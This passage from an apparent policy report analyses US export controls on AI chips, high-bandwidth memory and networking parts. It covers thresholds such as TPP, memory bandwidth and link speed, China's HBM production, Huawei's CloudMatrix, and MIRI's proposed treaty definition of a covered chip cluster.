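Density does not separate datacenter chips from gaming cards. The RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of 6.3, which are high enough for the upper tier. The bureau therefore excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for datacenters, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. It said it did not want the thresholds to catch more and more of these chips over time.

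The exclusion covers the RTX 4070 but not the RTX 4090. For consumer chips with a TPP above 4,800, the bureau created a procedure in which an exporter notifies it of a planned sale to China, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a full licence. Exporters can also use this procedure for lower-tier datacenter chips, but not for sales to military users. NVIDIA made a slower gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700 and the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 4090.

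Regulators now relied partly on the phrase "designed or marketed" to separate datacenter chips from consumer chips, as they had relied on link speed in 2022. NVIDIA's L40S server card uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, and neither has NVLink, but the L40S does not qualify for the consumer treatment because NVIDIA sells it for datacenters. Contributors to the Pluralis-8B training run used both kinds of card for the same work.

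### The H20 had slow arithmetic but fast memory

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside the lower tier, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It had 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and on 16-bit numbers with 32-bit totals it was slower than an RTX 5090. But it kept the H100's full NVLink speed and had 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100.

Under the roofline model, an H20 would take almost seven times as long as an H100 to do a large matrix multiplication, but could generate text for one user up to 19% faster. The 2023 rule therefore made the H20 much less useful for ordinary training but did not limit it for text generation, which takes up much of the computation in reinforcement learning.

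In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 based on its memory bandwidth and link speed. In a filing to investors, NVIDIA (2025) said it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA expected a $5.5 billion charge and that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

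Export rules already restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers. They define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had probably broken the restriction by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

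NVIDIA's filing gives no number for the new bandwidth limits. If they match the H20's speeds, 4,000 GB/s for memory and 900 GB/s for links, the RTX 5090 is far below both. But press reports put the memory limit at 1,400 GB/s, which the RTX 5090 exceeds by 28%.

NVIDIA's later gaming cards fit the lower figure. The RTX 5090 D, its first version of the RTX 5090 for China, had slower arithmetic (a TPP of 4,750) but kept the original 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth. In August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which had the same arithmetic speed but only 1,344 GB/s, 4% below the reported limit. This evidence is indirect, but NVIDIA would otherwise have had little reason to cut the bandwidth of a card that already met the arithmetic limit.

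By the time the new card came out, the government was reconsidering its H20 policy. According to Fortune, the government signalled in late July that it might allow sales to China again.

### The January 2026 rule limits arithmetic and memory together

Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews licence applications for China case by case if the chip's arithmetic performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It normally refuses applications for chips that reach either limit.

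NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for case-by-case review under these limits. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

In 2022 NVIDIA could avoid the rule by reducing either a chip's arithmetic speed or its link speed, and it reduced link speed. In 2026 a chip has to be below the limits on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth to get the better treatment. A new version of the H20 with very slow arithmetic and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would not qualify.

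Two other conditions discourage chips made for China. The rule applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. A chip's exports to China, measured by total TPP, also cannot exceed half its shipments to US customers, so the limit for a chip sold only in China would be zero. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

The memory limit counts GDDR as well as HBM, so it could eventually affect gaming cards. It does not count memory that a chip reaches over its links if the exporter includes that traffic in the chip's link speed. Exporters must report link speed, but the rule sets no maximum, so the H200 can qualify with 900 GB/s of NVLink, 50% above the 2022 threshold. If a later rule allowed new designs, a chipmaker could get around the memory limit by attaching a large pool of memory through fast links.

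In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that selling H200s under these conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. The thresholds therefore partly reflect commercial aims, and do not necessarily mark the point at which a chip becomes useful for large-scale training.

### The November 2026 rule counts arithmetic across a datacenter

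Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power remotely was not an export. A foreign datacenter could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips that it would have needed a licence to ship to China. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on shipments.

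An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a datacenter will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold applies to one datacenter or to several "linked data centers" that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s, 333 B200s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. Rubin's 8-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 140,000, so 86 Rubins, slightly more than one rack, would reach the threshold. The rule has no test for memory bandwidth or links, though these systems differ greatly in both. The 758 H200s have about twice the total memory bandwidth of the 86 Rubins, so they could generate more text when bandwidth is the limit.

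The H20 seems to be outside this rule, because it is below the 2023 thresholds that the new rule uses to identify advanced chips. If it did count, a datacenter could have more than 5,000 H20s before reaching 12 million TPP. Those H20s together would have over five times as much memory bandwidth as the H200s.

One advantage of counting total arithmetic is that the count applies to slow connections as well as fast ones. The older definition of a supercomputer requires the equipment to fit into a limited space, and the bureau explained in 2023 that the definition did not cover computers connected over long distances through the internet. The new definition of linked datacenters has no distance limit, so it could cover one company training a model across several sites.

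Customers might still divide a training run among unrelated cloud companies, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". A datacenter with 757 H200s, just below the threshold, could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Ten of them could do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and matching Grok 4's training run would take about 190. Low-communication training methods make it easier to divide a run this way. It is unclear whether the datacenters would count as linked if only the customer connected them.

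Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for such runs by monitoring how much data customers transfer and which addresses they contact. But the companies would have to share information, and customers could disguise the pattern, for instance by delaying exchanges.

### When gaming cards cross the thresholds

The table shows when a gaming card first crossed each threshold, or when one would if recent trends continued. The projections start from the RTX 5090 in January 2025 and use the earlier growth rates, with TPP doubling every 3.4 years, memory bandwidth every 4.1 years and PCIe speed every 3.2 years.

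| Threshold | Rule | RTX 5090 | First gaming card to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 | October 2022 and October 2023 | 6,704 | RTX 4090, October 2022 |
| Links of 600 GB/s | October 2022 | 128 GB/s | About 2032 |
| Density of 5.92, with TPP of 1,600 | October 2023 | 8.9 | RTX 4090, October 2022 |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s (reported) | April 2025 | 1,792 GB/s | RTX 5090, January 2025 |
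| Memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s (the H20's) | April 2025 | 1,792 GB/s | About 2029 |
| Links of 900 GB/s (the H20's) | April 2025 | 128 GB/s | About 2034 |
| TPP of 21,000 | January 2026 | 6,704 | About 2030 |
| Memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | January 2026 | 1,792 GB/s | About 2032 |
| Total TPP of 12 million | November 2026 | 6,704 | After 2060 for a single card |

These dates are rough because products improve in steps. PCIe speed doubles with each generation, so gaming cards would pass both 600 and 900 GB/s when they reach 1,024 GB/s, three generations from now, in about 2034. GDDR7 can supply at most about 3,070 GB/s over the RTX 5090's 512 data wires, so reaching 4,000 GB/s would take more wires or a new kind of memory.

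The last row describes a datacenter, so the number of gaming cards needed is a more useful comparison than a single card. That number would fall from about 1,790 now to about 900 by mid-2028 if the trend continued.

Apple's fastest desktop chip went from 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth in 2022 to 1,200 GB/s in 2026, and at that rate it would pass the 1,400 GB/s threshold in about 2028. Many ordinary devices already exceed a much lower pair of thresholds from October 2022, which Berkeley Lab gives as 8 trillion operations per second or links of 150 GB/s. Microsoft, for example, requires at least 40 trillion operations per second in a Copilot+ laptop. These lower thresholds carry much lighter restrictions, and in 2023 the bureau added the chips they cover to an existing licence exception for consumer devices.

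Consumer GPUs can also fall back below the 150 GB/s link threshold from one generation to the next. The RTX 3090 had about 176 GB/s in 2020, counting NVLink and PCIe together. The RTX 4090 had only 64 GB/s because NVIDIA had removed NVLink.

### Sparing gaming cards makes redesign easier

A threshold is useful only if gaming cards and the chips that regulators want to control differ enough on the measure it uses. For each measure, the table shows the ratio of each datacenter chip's value to that of the gaming card from the same generation.

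| Chips compared | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and RTX 3090 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| H100 and RTX 4090 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 14 |
| B200 and RTX 5090 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 14 |

In every generation, link speed separates datacenter chips from gaming cards better than memory bandwidth or arithmetic does. On current trends, a gaming card would match the H100's memory bandwidth in about 2028, its TPP in about 2029 and its link speed in about 2034. A threshold on any of these measures that is low enough to cover the H100 would also cover a gaming card by the corresponding date, unless the rule exempted consumer products.

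However, link speed is also easy for a chip maker to reduce. The H100's NVLink has 18 connections of 50 GB/s each, and leaving only eight on gives the H800's 400 GB/s. The maker can use the same silicon and keep its arithmetic and memory, so the redesigned chip remains valuable.

A lower link threshold would force this kind of redesign to give up more link speed, but it would also bring the limit closer to the speeds of gaming cards. If the limit were 200 GB/s, an H100's 128 GB/s of PCIe would leave only 72 GB/s for NVLink. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing a layer, transferring the results over PCIe took more than three times as long as computing them. But the next version of PCIe, which NVIDIA already uses in Blackwell datacenter chips, runs at 256 GB/s. Gaming cards would exceed the limit as soon as they adopted it, in about 2028 on the current trend.

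The rule could count NVLink but not PCIe. That would keep gaming cards exempt for longer, but datacenter chips could then use the faster PCIe connections to exchange data.

A limit on a chip's links also does little to restrict the cluster network. A 400-gigabit network connection carries 100 GB/s in both directions combined, less than the RTX 5090's PCIe slot, so any limit high enough to allow the slot would allow the connection too. DeepSeek relied on such a network when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on chips with slower NVLink.

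By contrast, a maker cannot reduce a chip's arithmetic performance to stay under a threshold without making it worse at training, but gaming cards reach arithmetic thresholds sooner. The RTX 5080, the model below the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 3,600, so the 4,800 threshold may soon affect more than the top gaming card. Raising it to 21,000, as the January 2026 rule does for licence reviews, keeps gaming cards below it for several more years but also eases the treatment of the H100 and H200.

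### The proposal to control memory and links inside servers

In a single point in their paper's conclusion, Kryś and colleagues suggest adding memory and networking criteria, but they propose no thresholds. Their focus on networking inside servers fits their account of low-communication training, which reduces traffic between copies of a model but not within each copy.

Memory latency is the weakest part of the proposal. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM responds to requests no faster than laptop memory, so a latency limit would not separate datacenter chips from consumer devices.

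Memory bandwidth separates datacenter from consumer hardware, but the proposal targets training, and a bandwidth limit would mainly restrict text generation. The limit would affect training more where developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model can do 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass, according to Kryś and colleagues.

Many separate consumer devices can generate answers for reinforcement learning, because they do not need fast links to one another. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory that can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Four M5 Ultra desktops together have as much memory bandwidth as one H200, yet each desktop is below even the reported 1,400 GB/s limit. A bandwidth limit could raise the cost of generating these answers, but it could not prevent people from doing so unless it also covered ordinary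 computers.

The case for controlling links inside servers is stronger, although developers can partly work around slow links. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, and Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on cards without NVLink, at roughly half the efficiency of a datacenter run. A buyer who faces no limit on arithmetic could make up for some of the lost efficiency by using more chips. A link limit would therefore work better alongside an arithmetic limit than as a replacement for it, provided that a chip exceeding either limit needed a licence. Gaming cards would still need an exception or an arithmetic limit high enough to permit them.

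Regulators would also have to decide which links count. The NVLink connection inside NVIDIA's RTX Spark laptop chip equals the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s, although it does not help the laptop communicate with other computers. The January 2026 rule avoids this problem by excluding connections between chips in the same package. The exclusion also applies to the very fast connection between the two large pieces of silicon in datacenter chips such as the B200 and Rubin. As makers put more silicon into each package, a limit on external links would cover less of the communication involved in training.

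## Controls on high-bandwidth memory and networking parts

Thresholds on finished chips limit what a country can buy, but they don't stop it from making its own. Another government can slow that production by restricting parts that the country's chip makers have to import. Whether this works depends mostly on who can make the part. It works best if only a few companies can, the government has power over all of them, and buyers have no good substitute.

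### The December 2024 rule on HBM

Until late 2024, US rules restricted AI processors but let Chinese companies buy large amounts of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them. According to the think tank CSIS's report *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, got its HBM from the same foreign companies as NVIDIA, mostly from Samsung.

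The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China if its "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth divided by the area it covers, is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau chose density because chip makers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth by using a larger number of smaller stacks. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

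The test separates HBM from consumer memory by a wide margin. An HBM3E stack supplies up to 1,254 GB/s from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of about 10 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of the RTX 5090's 16 memory chips supplies 112 GB/s from a 168-square-millimetre package, a density of 0.67. Even at the highest speed in the GDDR7 standard, the density would be only 1.1. The speed of each data wire on NVIDIA's top gaming card doubled between 2018 and 2025, and at that rate gaming memory would reach the threshold in about 2035. Phone memory might reach it sooner. Samsung's planned LPW DRAM, which would supply more than 200 GB/s, would exceed the threshold if its package were smaller than 100 square millimetres.

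Two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean, so a rule on American exports alone would have covered only Micron. The United States claims authority over Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM because they make it with American equipment. According to CSIS, the rule also covers sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau normally refuses licences for Chinese companies and approves them for American and other foreign companies operating in China.

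The rule exempts HBM packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. These chips are instead subject to the ordinary thresholds on arithmetic and performance density. China can therefore still legally get advanced HBM inside finished chips, including the H200s that the bureau has considered for licences since January 2026. AI Frontiers points out that the H200 gives Chinese companies more memory bandwidth than domestic chips could offer.

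A licence exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3 that American and allied companies send to packaging plants they own and run, even in China. (CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold for the whole rule, but the rule's own text sets it at 2.)

### The suppliers and the stockpile

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 97% of the world's HBM, which accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost. Somala's newer estimate puts memory at nearly two-thirds of component costs. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites HBM revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. The Chinese company CXMT had 10% of all DRAM revenue but almost no share of the HBM market.

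The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China that month. AI Frontiers values them at more than $1 billion and notes that the US government had signalled the controls for nine months. Together with earlier purchases, this gave China about 13 million foreign stacks. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so China had enough for about 1.6 million chips, or roughly two years of production at the 2025 rate.

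Stockpiled memory becomes less useful as chips change. Epoch AI reports that most of the remaining Samsung stacks are HBM2E, an older type that does not fit the 950DT, Huawei's newest chip with HBM. Huawei can use them only to keep making the 910C, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

Some controlled memory has still reached China since the rule took effect, and Reuters reports that it can cost several times the normal price. If HBM is half of a chip's production cost and its price triples, the chip costs twice as much to make.

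There is good evidence that the shortage has held back Chinese chip production. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with domestic HBM. They also note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but not to allow more access to chipmaking machines or foreign chip factories. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (September 2026) reported that the 950DT's price had risen 20 to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000.

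At $37,000, Huawei's 950DT offers only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as NVIDIA's B300. It would match the B300 at the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumed, so the higher price weakens one argument for Huawei's chips.

### China's own HBM

Estimates of China's HBM production in 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks. AI Frontiers' best guess in February was 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. That calculation assumes eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the packaged chips work, so it is right only if each "die" is a complete stack, which normally contains eight or more dies. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, another Chinese manufacturer, could supply enough HBM for about 240,000 units of a 96 GB version of the 950DT.

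The last column compares the chips' arithmetic capacity, using Epoch AI's method of dividing each chip's TPP by the H100's.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chips that Chinese HBM could supply | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | About 200,000 to 240,000 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 600,000 H100-class chips | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | About 120,000 |

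Later news that year supports the lower estimates. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites Korean reporting that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. CXMT then began trial production of the next generation, HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027.

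In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as much memory as SK Hynix for each usable unit. One of Reuters' sources said the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. According to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume as of late November.

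Downing also reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, says this memory gives the 950DT 4 TB/s of bandwidth and that the next chip, the Ascend 960, will have 9.6 TB/s in early 2027. That would be more than the B300's 8 TB/s but only half of Rubin's 19.2 TB/s.

Huawei's design has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4, so a stack could supply 1 TB/s with each wire carrying only 2 gigabits per second, about a quarter of HBM4's per-wire speed. Huawei joins five layers of memory by hybrid bonding, which presses the copper contacts of two silicon wafers directly together. CFi.CN cites analysts who say this avoids the need for the most advanced chip-printing machines, but its report isn't neutral, since it also promotes Chinese equipment suppliers as beneficiaries. Huawei may give more details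 in February 2027, when it plans to present a paper at the chip-design conference ISSCC, according to the Japanese technology site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and NVIDIA will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI calculates that this share could be about 1% through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei also obtained foreign HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

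### Whether an AI chip can do without HBM

Huawei may already be making AI chips without HBM. Epoch AI concludes that the memory in the Ascend 950PR is probably closer to LPDDR, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth is also 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. The 950PR accounts for 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, and about 43% of their arithmetic capacity.

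Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating an answer. The chip can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its break-even intensity is 625 operations per byte, close to the H100's 591. Memory should therefore limit the 950PR little more than it limits an H100 in the large matrix multiplications of ordinary training. But when running an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight for one user, the 950PR can generate at most 400 tokens per second, compared with about 840 for an H100 and 1,000 for a 950DT. LPDDR also uses more than twice as much power as HBM for the same bandwidth.

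GDDR is another substitute, and cards with GDDR trained a model in the Pluralis-8B run. NVIDIA also announced the Rubin CPX, a datacenter chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 for processing long prompts. But the three companies that dominate HBM also make nearly all GDDR7, so GDDR gives China little independence. The United States could restrict GDDR too, although that would affect ordinary gaming cards.

Patel and colleagues consider GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for large-scale text generation and for the reinforcement learning behind leading models. The objection applies much less to prefill and the first stage of training.

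A chip can also keep its data in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor's silicon. The American company Groq's first AI chip had about 80 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, four times Rubin's memory bandwidth, but only 230 MB of capacity. Holding a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take about 610 of these chips. Cerebras, another American company, makes a chip from almost a whole silicon wafer. It has 44 GB of SRAM, so four could hold the model, but training it at 16 bytes per parameter would take 26. Cerebras instead keeps the weights in separate memory during training and streams them to the chip layer by layer.

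SRAM takes up much more room than HBM. The Cerebras chip stores about 1 MB per square millimetre, while a 36 GB stack of HBM3E stores about 300 MB in the same area. A country that replaced HBM with SRAM would need far more factory capacity for processors, but it could use older production methods. Groq made its first chip with a 14-nanometre process, which is less advanced than the 7-nanometre processes at SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's processors.

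The third substitute is DRAM bonded directly on top of the processor. This makes the wires extremely short, and the connection can cover the whole surface of the chip instead of one edge. Researchers at Alibaba and its partners demonstrated this in 2022 with 64 megabits of memory per square millimetre. On a processor the size of an H100, one layer at that density would hold about 6.5 GB, compared with the H100's 80 GB.

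More layers would add capacity but also trap the processor's heat, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot. Bonded memory is the substitute most likely to weaken the HBM rule over time. It uses the same kind of bonding as Huawei's HBM, and AI Frontiers notes that the December 2024 rules did not restrict equipment for this process. The finished chip would also be exempt from the HBM rule because its main function is processing.

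### Who makes the networking parts

A cluster network needs switches, which direct data between many chips or servers, and transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back for cables longer than a few metres. A few companies supply the chips inside the switches. Broadcom and Marvell sell them for Ethernet networks, while NVIDIA designs its own for InfiniBand and NVLink. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, manufactures nearly all the fastest switch chips.

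Huawei designs its own switch chips, and the Chinese company Centec sells Ethernet ones. By 2025, Centec's fastest chip could handle 25.6 terabits per second, compared with 102.4 for Broadcom's. Centec's chip matches the capacity of the NVIDIA switch that connects 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, the speed DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's switch is made with a 7-nanometre process, which SMIC also has. If the fastest switch chips were controlled, Chinese networks would therefore need more switches, making them larger and less efficient, but China could still build a network like DeepSeek's.

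Chip manufacturing may be easier to control than chip design. According to CSIS, the United States restricted TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, but Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC still makes the switch chips for Huawei's largest AI system and that Huawei is stockpiling them. If Huawei had to move this production to SMIC, the switch chips would compete with its AI processors for factory capacity. That would matter less while HBM is scarce, because SMIC can already make more processors than Huawei has memory for.

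Transceivers are a much worse target for export controls. Two Chinese companies, InnoLight and Eoptolink, are among the world's largest makers and supply American datacenters, so a broad restriction would invite China to withhold its own products. China depends more on foreign suppliers for some transceiver components, including fast lasers and the signal-processing chips that Broadcom and Marvell make. Over short distances, however, designers can leave out the signal-processing chip and have the chips at each end of the cable process the signal instead.

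### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses fast links to help make up for weaker chips. It connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that any chip can exchange data with any other at high speed. NVIDIA keeps its 72 chips in one rack partly because copper cables can carry NVLink signals only a short distance. Huawei's system is too spread out for copper, so it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, each rated at 400 gigabits per second.

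| System | CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA Blackwell rack | NVIDIA Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 72 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 288,000 |
| Total HBM (TB) | 49 | 14 | 21 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 1,380 |

In 2025, CloudMatrix outperformed NVIDIA's Blackwell rack on arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The Rubin rack now nearly matches CloudMatrix on arithmetic and has slightly more memory bandwidth, using less than a fifth as many chips.

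Each 910C can send about 350 GB/s over its links, compared with 900 GB/s for a Blackwell chip. The 910C's link bandwidth is about 0.45 bytes per 1,000 FLOP, almost the same as an H100 with NVLink. By the earlier formula, about 16 of Huawei's chips could share one layer before communication took longer than arithmetic. Huawei connects 384 chips at this bandwidth using standard optical parts, while an H100 server connects eight. Epoch AI says the size of these connected systems is arguably where Huawei competes best with NVIDIA.

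CloudMatrix's main drawback is its power consumption. It uses about 560 kilowatts, almost four times as much as the Blackwell rack and a little over twice as much per unit of arithmetic. This is easier to accept in a country with plenty of electricity.

This approach also needs a lot of HBM. CloudMatrix has 3,072 stacks and has more than twice as much HBM per unit of computing power as either NVIDIA rack. Fast links let Huawei combine weak chips, but every extra chip needs its own memory. The HBM rule therefore limits how many of these systems Huawei can build, even if it can make all the processors and links.

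### How long the controls could last

HBM is the most suitable part to control. The barrier it creates should remain strong for about two more years, but it is already weakening. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors will start to replace memory as its main limit. NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is set to grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period.

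China could catch up faster if CXMT solved its production problems. The company lacks the equipment to convert enough of its lines to HBM, and too much of the HBM it makes is defective. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to be able to process about 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and calculated that less than half of China's capacity could yield tens of millions of HBM stacks a year.

The length of the delay therefore depends on controls on both HBM and the equipment used to make it. The December 2024 rules restricted some machines that make the vertical connections in HBM stacks, and widened the definition of advanced DRAM production to include stacked memory. But they exempted companies in Japan and the Netherlands from some of the equipment restrictions, and the United States did not put CXMT on its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from supplying it without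 a licence. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand or move to newer generations.

AI Frontiers recommends restricting hybrid-bonding equipment, adding CXMT to the Entity List and pressing the Netherlands to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China. Allied governments would have to cooperate for these measures to work. Japan lobbied against tougher restrictions on CXMT on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that gets 45% of its revenue from China.

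A control on switch chips would probably raise China's costs for a few years, mainly by forcing it to use SMIC instead of TSMC. The control would have little effect on clusters that can run on 400-gigabit connections, which SMIC's existing processes can support.

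## Limits on the total memory and network speed of a cluster

Export controls apply when somebody sells or ships a chip, a part or computing time. A government could also regulate the machines that train large models, but it would have to decide when a collection of chips counts as one machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an early US rule of this kind. An October 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters with both more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) and networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

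### MIRI's definition of a cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people, uses a far lower threshold in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all have needed approval, but none was large enough to be banned.

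To enforce this, the treaty would require owners to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips with more arithmetic capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between the computers that hold them adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
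- They work together over a network.

Three servers with eight H100s each would be a covered cluster if they were in the same building. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP, the measure used in export controls) of 253,440, about 1/47 of the 12 million in the US rule on remote access.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. The owner of a slightly smaller, unregistered cluster could therefore reach the first threshold quickly but would struggle to reach the second.

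A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find datacenters with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They still allow for later cutting the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents. *Article II* of the treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

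The figure of 25 gigabits per second is a compromise. It is faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter, so ordinary people's computers would not count as a cluster just by being online, but it is much slower than the 400-gigabit connections that large AI clusters use for each chip.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the limit of 25 gigabits per second applies to each site or to the whole network. If a regulator added up the connections of every computer in a network, about 420 homes with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues compare the limit with a single internet connection, which suggests that they meant it to apply to each site.

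On that reading, low-communication training fits easily under the limit. Google's simulated training run across eight datacenters needed only 0.84 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training over ordinary internet connections and found that slow links raise the cost of a large run about threefold but do not prevent it.

Such a run would still break the treaty, because the third condition covers any chips that work together over a network. But that condition is harder to enforce, because proving that two distant sites are training the same model requires evidence about their software or traffic, whereas an inspector can measure a connection's speed by examining the equipment.

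### Why MIRI added a memory limit

In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a broader definition of a covered cluster, which now also includes any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Five months earlier, Scher and colleagues had written that memory mattered less than the number of operations per second.

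MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware. The operator would also need five times as many sites, because each could hold fewer chips.

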